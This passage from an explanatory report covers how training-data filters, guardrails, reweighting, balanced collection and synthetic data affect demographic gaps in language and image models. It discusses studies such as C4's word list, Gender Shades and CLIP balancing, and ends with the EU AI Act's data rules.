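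Below the limit, they suggest translating the user's question into English, letting an ordinary language model answer it, and translating the answer back. They tried this for Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada. First they had a language model match sentences in bilingual news articles and children's books. They trained a translation system on these pairs and used it to translate other Inuktitut text into English. This gave them more pairs, with imperfect English but Inuktitut written by people, for training the system to translate from English into Inuktitut.

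Their translation system scored about 4 points higher than a commercial one on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. Answering through translation was about 14% more accurate than asking the model directly in Inuktitut. This approach lets speakers use the model's English-language knowledge, but any mistake in translating the question carries over into the answer, and the model learns no Inuktitut.

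## Filtering the training data

A model may know little about a group because the web contains little text about that group, or because the developer removed the text. Before training, developers run web pages and images through filters that remove pornography, hate speech and junk. The filters reduce the model's harmful output, but they also discard harmless material, more for some groups than for others. A developer can correct this by changing the filter, but the model improves only after it is trained on the restored material.

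### What the filters look for

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight strategies for keeping harmful text out of training data. Some developers take text only from trusted sources, and others block whole websites. Three kinds of filter judge the text itself:

- A word list removes every document that contains a listed word, whatever the context.
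- A toxicity classifier scores how insulting, obscene or threatening a text is, and the developer removes everything above a threshold. One widely used classifier, Perspective API, learned from online comments that people had rated. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and according to Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, its documentation suggests thresholds anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9.
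- A quality classifier keeps text that resembles a reference collection, such as Wikipedia and books, and removes the rest. It doesn't look for harm.

Outsiders can rarely check how such filters affect a particular chatbot. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers had published less about their filtering over time, and that reports on some well-known models, including DeepSeek-V3, did not mention a filter for harmful text. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open datasets.

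### How a filter shrinks a group's share

Suppose a collection has a million documents, 20,000 of them in a minority dialect. In each dialect, 5% of the documents are harmful, and a filter removes 90% of those. It also removes 2% of the harmless documents in the majority dialect and 30% in the minority dialect.

| | Majority dialect | Minority dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Documents before filtering | 980,000 | 20,000 |
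| Harmful documents removed | 44,100 | 900 |
| Harmless documents removed | 18,620 | 5,700 |
| Documents left | 917,280 | 13,400 |

The filter reduces the minority dialect's share of the collection from 2% to 1.4%. In that dialect, it discards more than six harmless documents for every harmful one. Only separate false-positive rates for each dialect reveal this, because the filter looks excellent overall. It cuts harmful documents from 5% of the collection to about 0.5% and removes fewer than 3% of the harmless ones.

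Developers often apply several filters in a row, which compounds the loss. If three filters each made these mistakes independently, together they would keep 94% of the harmless documents in the majority dialect but only 34% of those in the minority dialect.

### The word list behind C4

The best-known example is C4, a collection of English web pages that Google used to train its T5 language models. The word list used to filter it was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of C4 with and without the list. The list had removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, probably because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word.

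When the researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups, while other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Of the identity terms they tested, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear in removed documents. They read a small sample of these documents and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be harmless. Most of the sample was therefore the kind of text the list targets, but the harmless documents included discussions of same-sex marriage.

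Dodge and colleagues also used a program to guess each document's dialect. The list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

African American English would have been rare in C4 even without the blocklist. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) put its share at 0.07% of documents with the list and 0.11% without it. The share was at most 0.18% in the 12 open collections they examined. They suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters, because natural conversation in the dialect is scarce online.

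The dialect figures are also less precise than they look. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to check C4 texts that the same program had classified as African American English. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the program gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave a probability over 90%. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42% therefore includes both real dialect and pages that only share some of its vocabulary.

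The list removed some text that was worth removing. The speakers more often judged texts inappropriate or stereotyped in the version of C4 that was not filtered with the list, but they agreed so little on these judgments that the comparison is weak evidence. Still, restoring everything would bring back caricatures of the dialect along with genuine examples.

### Newer filters and African American English

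Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal numbers of web pages in African American English and White mainstream English. Thirteen gave the African American English pages lower average scores, which makes those pages more likely to be removed. Two of the three exceptions were quality filters that used Wikipedia as an example of good text.

This suggests that replacing a word list with a classifier does not solve the problem. It doesn't show how many pages a developer would lose, because that depends on the threshold. The test also used only pages that the dialect program rated at least 80% likely to contain the dialect. In C4, native speakers had found the dialect in fewer than a third of such texts, so some filters may have given pages low scores because they were junk.

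Counts of removed text also don't show how the finished model will behave. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites two earlier studies which found that detoxifying the training data marginalised dialects and mentions of minorities. It is less clear whether filters also cause the prejudice against dialect speakers that Hofmann and colleagues found, because none of these studies compared how the same model judges speakers when trained with and without a filter.

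### Filters and mentions of women

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on web sentences that named people listed in Wikidata, a public database. They sorted the people by gender and by whether they came from Western or post-colonial countries. The table shows the share of mentions that five of the filters removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
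|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma dataset | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Quality classifier modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier modelled on pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list removed mentions of women at almost twice the rate of mentions of men, but the losses were small. Part of the difference comes from what the filters target, since the Western women they removed most often were pornographic actors.

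The quality classifiers removed far more text, including a larger share of the mentions of men than of women, but they were poor at removing harmful text. The one modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those that other filters had marked as harmful. The other kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the harmful ones. Quality filtering therefore increased the share of harmful sentences in the text. Longpre and colleagues similarly found that quality filtering improved trained models' results on most tasks but substantially increased their toxic output.

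### Guardrails that flag the same groups

Even if a developer restores text about a group to the training data, a guardrail may still block the model from discussing that group. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) audits four training-data filters and three guardrails: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the academic model MD-Judge.

C4's word list flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. All three guardrails showed a similar pattern. These four systems flagged transgender mentions 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender mentions, and they also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The other three systems, all filters, flagged transgender mentions at about the same rate as cisgender mentions or slightly less often.

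Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only from sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The percentages therefore don't measure how likely a filter is to remove an ordinary sentence about transgender people. The ratios are evidence of uneven treatment among the flagged sentences, but the gap across the whole web could be larger or smaller.

The most extreme figures are for Central America. The word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned people from the region, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%. The paper doesn't say how many sentences this was. It reports 9,975 for all 17 world regions together and analyses only regions with at least 50. Another filter flagged 0.2% of the Central American sentences, so there were probably at least about 400, because even one flagged sentence out of fewer would round to 0.3% or more.

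The sample is therefore probably not tiny, but its sentences may not be independent. A few sites repeating the same sexual advertisement hundreds of times could produce rates like these. Researchers need to read the sentences themselves to interpret the rates, which do not show that filters remove nearly all text about Central America.

Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence that the Dolma classifier flagged as toxic described how doctors examine a wart.

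The true error rate may well be lower, because the researchers deliberately included more sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are likely to be harder than sentences that every system flags. The two students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but they would often have agreed by chance because they usually chose to keep a sentence. After correcting for chance, their agreement was moderate (0.46, where 1 is perfect). Two people also can't represent the many groups whose text the filters affect.

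### Reweighting the images for DALL·E 2

OpenAI corrected a gap that its data filter had created, and kept the filter. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed violent and sexual images from its image generator's training data. To test the filter, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier generator, one on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on unfiltered data produced more images of men than women, while the copy trained on filtered data produced almost only images of men.

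The likely cause showed up in the captions, where filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men and that the classifier was biased against images of women.

The repair gives extra weight in training to the kinds of image that the filter removed most:

1. Draw equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets.
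2. Train a simple classifier to estimate the probability, p, that an image came from the unfiltered set.
3. Give each image that remains after filtering a weight of p / (1 − p).
4. Multiply the image's training loss by this weight.

OpenAI's illustration starts with equal numbers of cats and dogs and a filter that removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Dogs make up half of the unfiltered set but a third of the filtered one. For a dog, p is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.33), or 0.6, and the weight is 1.5. For a cat, p is 0.43 and the weight is 0.75. Each remaining dog counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original balance.

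The classifier has to be fairly weak. A powerful one could learn exactly which images the filter removes, instead of broad categories such as pictures of women.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original values. OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights. On the prompts where OpenAI had found bias, the model's images then came much closer to the unfiltered model's. A developer may therefore be able to repair this kind of gap without retraining from scratch.

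But the method restores only the balance that existed before filtering, and the unfiltered model already drew too few female chief executives. As with the eye-bag photos, reweighting also can't add variety that the remaining images lack.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that, for the next version, the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst material, partly to reduce the bias against generating women. By default, DALL·E 3 tended to show people who looked White, young and female, though the change of filter may not have been the reason. An early version also sometimes produced suggestive images from innocent prompts, especially of women, so OpenAI added checks on the output. Loosening a training-data filter can thus increase the need for later safeguards.

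### Choosing images by language or quality

Filters that aren't meant to remove harmful content can also create gaps. *No Filter* (2024) compares two models that learned to match images with text, one trained only on English image–text pairs and the other on a worldwide set. On Dollar Street, a collection of photos of household objects from around the world, the worldwide model scored 48.3% and the English one 46.1%. On a standard test of matching photos to captions, the English model scored 56.7% and the worldwide one 52.8%. A developer who chose between the filters using only the standard test would pick the English one, even though it serves other countries worse.

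In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) found that a common quality filter reduced cultural diversity even in their dataset of 100 billion image–text pairs. The filter uses an existing model, CLIP, to keep pairs where the text fits the image.

Without a quality filter, the extra data helped most with less familiar places. One model was trained on 10 billion pairs, repeated ten times, and another on 100 billion pairs seen once, so both used the same amount of computation. Accuracy at identifying where Dollar Street photos were taken rose from 35.9% to 41.7% with the larger dataset, while results on standard Western-centred tests hardly changed. A strict quality filter is likely to discard rare examples of this kind.

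### The case for filtering

Filtering reduces harmful output. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a billion parameters on C4 alone or on C4 plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. They had the models continue thousands of prompts and used Perspective API to score the toxicity of the results from 0 to 100. When 4chan made up 10% of the training data, average toxicity was 49.5 on ToxiGen, whose toxic prompts concern 13 demographic groups, and 46.1 on a second test. Without 4chan, the scores were 41.4 and 31.2.

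The effects of filtering may also last longer than those of post-training. Li and colleagues cite research which found that preference training bypasses a model's ability to produce toxic text without erasing it, and that even innocent fine-tuning can bring toxic text back. OpenAI gave a related reason for its strict image filter, saying that adding missing material later is much easier than making a model forget something. However, the filter removed about 5% of the images, and most of those broke none of OpenAI's rules.

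Filtering can also make models less capable. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently filtered data. Removing toxic text reduced toxic output, but it also made the models worse at recognising toxic text and at answering questions in a range of subjects. A moderation tool built on such a model may protect minorities from abuse less well.

### When some toxic data helps

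Removing all toxic text can be counterproductive if a developer plans to detoxify the model after pretraining. Li and colleagues applied several repairs to their models, with these results on ToxiGen.

| Repair after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| An instruction to avoid toxic content | 32.1 | 29.1 |
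| Weak activation steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong activation steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model whose training data included 4chan started out more toxic than the clean model but was less toxic after every repair, and the second test showed the same pattern. Strong steering made it worse at predicting text in general, but medium steering lowered its toxicity score to 8.2 while doing about as much damage as strong steering did to the clean model.

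Li and colleagues propose that a model needs enough examples of toxicity to represent it separately from other ideas. If it has seen few, its internal direction for toxicity overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those concepts too. As evidence, simple classifiers trained on the models' activations recognised toxic text more accurately when pretraining had included 4chan. With steering, the benefit of including toxic data peaked at about 10% toxic data.

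The experiment used small models and measured toxicity only with Perspective API, which sometimes marks neutral text as toxic. It does not justify releasing a base model trained on 4chan, because the advantage appeared only after a further repair. It also did not test whether the models served any group better. A group that has lost harmless text to a filter needs that text restored, and adding abusive text does not do this.

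Developers can also label toxic text instead of removing it. One method labels each training document as toxic or non-toxic, then starts each prompt with the non-toxic label. In Li and colleagues' comparison, this lowered the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 19.0 but barely changed the score on the second test.

Adding good examples may achieve more than stricter filtering. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model behaved better when its training data included synthetic documents showing AI systems behaving well. Filtering out existing discussion of AI as well brought only marginal gains, which shrank further after post-training. These results may not apply to stereotypes about people, which are spread through far more of the web.

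### Testing a filter before training

A developer can measure how often a filter wrongly removes harmless documents without training a language model. People who know the group well collect harmless documents by and about it, and the developer runs the filter on these and on a similar set for other groups. With 200 documents per group, a measured false-positive rate of 30% would be accurate to within about 6 percentage points, easily enough to distinguish it from 2%. The developer can then read a sample of the removed documents to see whether a particular word or topic is responsible.

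For dialects, it is better to compare versions of the same text, as Hofmann and colleagues did. *Not Safe for All* (2026) does this for image generators' safety filters, pairing each standard English prompt with paraphrases in five dialects. All six versions of a prompt go into the same set, either training or test, as with several photos of one patient.

The researchers then retrain the filter on different mixtures of standard English and dialect. They also try Group DRO, treating each combination of dialect and toxicity label as a group, but this method can't work if the training data contains no dialect. So a developer who prefers to repair the filter by changing the training method still needs to collect some examples of the dialect.

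## Collecting and rebalancing training data

Loosening a filter only restores data the developer had already collected. If a group was scarce in that data to begin with, the developer has to find new examples, give the existing ones more weight or generate artificial ones. The best-known case is programs that guess gender from a photo, because outside researchers tested them before and after the companies corrected them.

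### Gender Shades

Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in one dataset that researchers used to test facial analysis programs. A program could have misclassified all of them and still scored over 95%. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, therefore built a more balanced test from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because many of the members are women. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I–III as lighter and IV–VI as darker.

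In April and May 2017, "Gender Shades" tested gender classification programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on portraits of parliamentarians. Overall accuracy was between 88% and 94%, but most of the errors were on darker-skinned women.

| Share misclassified, 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
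| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* reports that two of the programs misidentified the gender of women with the darkest skin type almost 47% of the time, which is close to the 50% error rate of random guessing.

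Photo quality was not the main cause of the higher error rate for darker-skinned women. The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others, so Buolamwini and Gebru separately checked the 437 South African portraits, which were sharp, consistent and included people of many skin tones. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this set and nobody else.

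The companies had not described their training data, so outsiders could not count the examples. Buolamwini and Gebru thought skin tone might be only part of the problem, because darker skin may go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were also rare in the training photos.

### What the companies changed

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results in December 2017. IBM released a new version 66 days later, and Microsoft and Face++ released theirs after about six months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on the same portraits, which none of the companies had received.

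| Company | Darker-skinned women misclassified, 2017 | 2018 | Everyone misclassified, 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |

Lighter-skinned men, who had the least to gain, did no worse than before, so the gap did not narrow at their expense. The exact figures are less certain than they look because the test includes only about 270 darker-skinned women. Microsoft's 1.5% error rate for this group means about four people were misclassified, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 4%.

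The companies in this case changed more than their data, although people often cite it as proof that better data closes gaps. Microsoft said it had expanded its training and test sets, started new data collections focused on skin tone, gender and age, and improved its classifier. Watson's chief architect at IBM told the MIT Media Lab that the new model used half a million images "with balanced types" and a different, more robust neural network. He added that the work had taken eight or nine months and was not specifically a response to the paper. Raji and Buolamwini found little from Face++, though they searched only English-language sources.

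Separating the two causes would have required training a company's old network on the new photos, or its new network on the old ones, and none of the three companies published such a test. Microsoft and IBM both stressed the role of data, which probably accounts for much of the improvement. The case shows that a company that controls both its data and its model can close most of a large gap within months. However, even with new data and a new network, IBM's system still misclassified one in six darker-skinned women.

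IBM's own test had put that figure at 3.5%. The results differed because IBM counted only the answers in which its program had at least 99% confidence. Buolamwini and Gebru had already shown that the program was least confident about darker-skinned women, so this threshold excluded many of the hardest cases. A developer who lets a model withhold uncertain answers should report how often it does so for each group.

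Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first study had not named. Amazon's system misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. Nobody had tested these two in 2017, so they aren't a proper control group, but their results suggest that the gap was not closing on its own across the industry.

### Face recognition since then

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs ongoing tests of age estimation and of face recognition, which decides whether two photos show the same person. It does not currently list a test of gender classification, so there is no direct update to these results. In 2019, NIST reported that most of the face recognition algorithms it examined worked better for some groups than for others. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for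 White faces.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, compares false match rates across 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that three in 100,000 comparisons overall produce a false match, then reports the lowest and highest group rates and the ratio between them.

NIST also finds that the two kinds of error likely have different causes. Missed matches depend heavily on the photo. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height can catch very tall or short people at a bad angle. False match rates vary between groups even when the photos are excellent, and one possible reason is that the training data included too few people from some groups. More training data could therefore plausibly reduce false matches, while an airport with many missed matches may do better to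 adjust its cameras.

In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that demographic disparities were shrinking among the newest age-estimation algorithms. This is encouraging, but age estimation is a different task, and the article doesn't show whether new data reduced the disparities.

### Making existing examples count for more

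Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 training photos show a neglected group, and the developer can't collect more. The developer could discard 8,000 of the other photos at random, leaving 1,000 of each. Or they could keep all the photos and either show the model each of the 1,000 nine times as often or multiply the loss on each by nine. OpenAI used a more refined form of this loss weighting to undo the effect of its filter on DALL·E 2.

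Weighting has a statistical cost. If each example has weight w, the weighted set gives averages about as noisy as an equally weighted set of size

effective size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

Here the weights add up to 9,000 × 1 + 1,000 × 9 = 18,000, and their squares add up to 9,000 × 1 + 1,000 × 81 = 90,000. The effective size is 18,000² / 90,000, or 3,600 photos. That is well below 10,000 but more than the 2,000 that remain after discarding.

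However, the formula doesn't account for memorisation. A large network can memorise a repeated photo instead of learning what the group looks like. This may be why discarding surplus images worked better than repeating scarce ones when Kirichenko and colleagues retrained last layers. Weighting also magnifies labelling errors, since one mislabelled photo from the small group does as much damage as nine from the large one.

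Collecting new photos avoids repeating existing ones, but the new photos can introduce misleading patterns. If every added photo of a darker-skinned person came from the same studio, the model might learn to recognise the studio's lighting. It is safer to collect from several sources and keep one only for testing.

### Why balanced data can still produce bias

Balancing works on attributes that someone has labelled, and photos contain many that nobody has. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) examined networks that name the objects or actions in photos of people. The researchers trained a second classifier to guess each person's gender from the labels alone. They compared its performance on the true labels with its performance on the network's predicted labels. To make the comparison fair, they added random errors to the true labels until these were as inaccurate as the predicted ones.

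Gender was easier to guess from the predicted labels than from the true ones, so the networks had strengthened the link between gender and objects. They strengthened it about as much after the data was balanced so that each label appeared equally often with men and with women.

A likely reason is that a network can still use unlabelled things in the picture. Even if ovens appear equally often with men and women, the rest of the kitchen may differ. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) later found cues to gender throughout two widely used image collections, from people's poses and positions to the average colour of the picture, and concluded that removing all such cues is largely infeasible. Balancing a dataset on gender and a list of objects therefore does not guarantee a balanced model.

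### Balancing image–text data

Modern image models usually learn from pictures and their captions instead of a fixed list of labels. CLIP, the best-known type, has one network for images and one for text, and training pushes a picture and its caption towards similar lists of numbers. The trained model can classify a photo by checking which of several phrases fits it best. For *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 such models to find out what balancing the data achieves.

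They distinguished two kinds of bias:

- Representation bias is the largest difference between a group's share and its target share. If women should appear in half of the images but appear in 20%, the bias is 0.3.
- Association bias is the largest difference in how often a label goes with one group and with everyone else. If 6% of images of men and 1% of images of women have the label "pilot", the bias is 0.05.

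To measure representation bias in the finished model, the researchers showed it thousands of ordinary photos and compared the average probabilities it gave to "man" and "woman". To measure association bias, they checked whether the model linked occupations more strongly with photos of men or of women.

One balancing method selects data in which men and women are equally common and gender is unrelated to occupation. Applying it removed about 10% of the examples and reduced both representation bias and association bias. A larger training set alone did little to reduce representation bias, and longer training on the original data made association bias worse.

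They also tried to deal with unlabelled cues. A model might link pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. So in a second version they also removed the correlation between gender and a list of related things that a language model had suggested, such as computers and briefcases. Representation bias fell further, but association bias was worse than with simple balancing. The researchers think the method could not satisfy so many constraints at once and lost some accuracy on the most important ones.

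The most useful experiment for choosing between fine-tuning and retraining varied when the models saw balanced data. Each model trained on a billion image–text pairs, and the researchers switched between the original and the balanced data partway through. Representation bias depended mainly on whichever data came last, even if that was only 10% of the training. Association bias depended on the total time spent on balanced data, whether that time came first or last.

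Fine-tuning on balanced data can therefore quickly correct a model that says "man" too often. A model that links men with particular jobs needs much more training on balanced data, perhaps nearly as much as a new run would take. This fits the earlier result that the bias in Wang and Russakovsky's networks faded as the fine-tuning set grew.

Balancing made the models better at classifying images but tended to make them worse at matching images with captions. With a newer type of model and a filter that kept only well-matched pairs, balancing no longer made matching worse. The right caption was among the top five for 87% of images, up from 86%, and accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77% to 77.5%. But filters of this kind can also remove pictures from less familiar cultures, so a developer could repair one gap and widen another. The study covered only perceived gender and occupation. Alabdulmohsin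 and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but is not enough to make a model behave fairly in use.

### Training on the whole world's images

Many developers keep only pictures with English captions. *No Filter* showed that standard tests miss the harm this does, and also examined whom it harms and whether fine-tuning can reverse it. The researchers trained three types of model, each three times, on 10 billion image–text pairs. They trained one type only on pairs with English captions, another on pairs from the whole world, and the third on the worldwide pictures with their captions machine-translated into English.

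Models trained on English-only data scored 43.8% at naming landmarks from 84 countries, compared with 46.2% for models trained on worldwide data and 49.5% for those trained on worldwide data with captions translated into English. Since translation helped, much of the benefit seems to come from the pictures rather than from learning more languages.

On photos of household objects, the English-only model recognised 62.4% of those from the richest homes and 29.9% of those from the poorest. Training on worldwide pictures with translated captions narrowed this gap from 32.5 points to 27.4. Accuracy improved more for the poorest homes than for the rich ones, but it fell on photos from North America and Europe. About five-sixths of the gap remained, so worldwide web data is a partial repair at best, presumably because people in the poorest homes post few photos of their household objects in any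 language.

The order of training mattered. Models trained first on English-only data still lagged on the worldwide tests after fine-tuning on worldwide data. Models trained first on worldwide data and then briefly on English-only data matched or beat the English-only models on the standard, Western-centred tests, and still did better on the worldwide ones.

This seems to conflict with the finding that the last data a model sees determines its representation bias. The likely explanation is that a general preference for "man" over "woman" is easy to shift, while learning to recognise thousands of unfamiliar objects takes long exposure. A developer who wants a model to work worldwide should therefore put the broad data into pretraining and specialise the model afterwards.

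### Synthetic examples

When real examples are scarce, a generator can make artificial ones. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, using tissue slides, chest X-rays and photos of skin. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a diffusion model on the available medical images, including ones without a diagnosis.
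2. Teach it to generate an image for a given diagnosis and, where useful, a given characteristic such as the patient's sex or the hospital.
3. Generate extra images of the rare combinations.
4. Train the classifier on a mixture of real and generated images, and test it on real ones.

The classifiers became more accurate and the gaps between groups narrowed, both on images like those in the training set and on images from other sources. One advantage is that the generator can learn from unlabelled images, and hospitals have far more of these than labelled ones. It can learn what dark skin looks like from thousands of ordinary photos and what a disease looks like from a few hundred diagnosed ones, then combine the two.

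The main risk is that the generator gets the combination wrong. If a rash looks red on light skin and purple or brown on dark skin, a generator trained without examples on dark skin may put the red version on a darker background. The classifier would then learn to look for the wrong sign, and a test on generated images would not reveal the mistake. Before using such images, a developer should have specialists check a sample from each group. Synthetic examples make the most sense when there are some real examples of each combination, and they can't replace a test set of real images.

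### Why steady gains need ever more data

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how much an image–text model's performance on a concept depends on how often the concept appears in its training data. They counted about 4,000 concepts in five pretraining datasets and compared the counts with the results of 34 models. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

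accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

If a is 10 points and b is 12, a concept with 100 examples has an accuracy of 34%, one with 1,000 has 46%, and one with 10,000 has 58%. Each additional 12 points requires ten times as many examples, which is what "exponential" means here.

Collecting more general web data is a very slow way to improve coverage of a small group. If a billion web pictures include 100 of a group's traditional dress, a developer who keeps collecting in the same way needs another nine billion to reach 1,000. Swapping one general web collection for another also does little, and it barely changed stereotypes in the 25 language models that Yahia and colleagues compared.

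Targeted collection looks much better by the same formula. Finding 900 more pictures of the dress would gain the full 12 points, while adding 900 pictures of something that already has 100,000 would gain about a twentieth of a point. The model does worst on the smallest groups, but each new example of them also helps the most, provided someone can find it and label it correctly.

The formula describes a pattern across many concepts and may not predict any particular one. Most of the concepts were things such as animals, vehicles and objects, so applying the formula to groups of people is an inference. The pattern also can't hold indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

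### Consent and privacy

Targeted collection seeks out photos or records of people who may have good reasons to distrust the collector. After *Gender Shades*, IBM built Diversity in Faces, a dataset of photos that people had posted on Flickr under open licences. The licences allowed copying, but the people in the photos had not agreed to appear in a dataset for face recognition. A repair meant to help a group can therefore expose its members to a technology that police may use on them.

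Sony released its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in 2025. It contains 10,318 photos of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants consented, were paid, described their own ancestry and pronouns, and can have their photos removed. Because participants described themselves, the dataset doesn't rely on strangers or classifiers to guess who belongs to which group, as most face datasets do.

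Sony intended FHIBE for testing models for bias, not for general training, and its size fits that purpose. IBM's corrected model used about 50 times as many images as FHIBE contains. With an average of 24 people per country, FHIBE can reveal large differences between broad groups but can't give a reliable error rate for each country. It shows that developers can test for gaps without taking photos from the web. It is less clear whether anyone will pay to collect training data on the same terms. Deleting a photo from a training dataset also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

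### What European law asks

Under *Article 10* of the European Union's AI Act, developers of systems classed as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device, must identify relevant gaps in their data and how to address them. They must also examine the data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to prevent or reduce those biases. The training, validation and test sets must be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system will be used, and take account of the place and setting in which it will operate.

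The article doesn't require equal numbers from each group or limit the difference in error rates between them. Developers can choose how to address a gap, whether by collecting, reweighting or generating data, as long as the result suits the system's purpose. Test sets fall under the same rules, so a hospital tool tested almost entirely on light skin would be hard to defend even if its training data were diverse.

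As of December 2026, none of this is binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by their own safety laws. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but developers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

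A related provision on the use of sensitive data already applies. Data protection law restricts the use of information such as ethnicity and health, which developers often need to find a gap at all. The AI Act had allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026 the European Union extended this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI, without requiring them to look for bias.

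Under these strict conditions, the developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, must keep the sensitive data secure and away from other parties, and must delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These rules protect the people in the dataset but could make a repair harder to verify. An outside auditor may not be able to see the group labels, and a developer who has deleted them would have to collect them again to check whether the gap had returned after the next update.

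## Changing what the model is trained to optimise

If a model is trained to predict the wrong thing, or its objective allows it to perform poorly on a small group, better data won't repair the gap. The developer has to change the objective, either by choosing a new label or by changing how training adds up the model's errors.

### Predicting costs instead of illness

The best-known example of training on the wrong label is an algorithm that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

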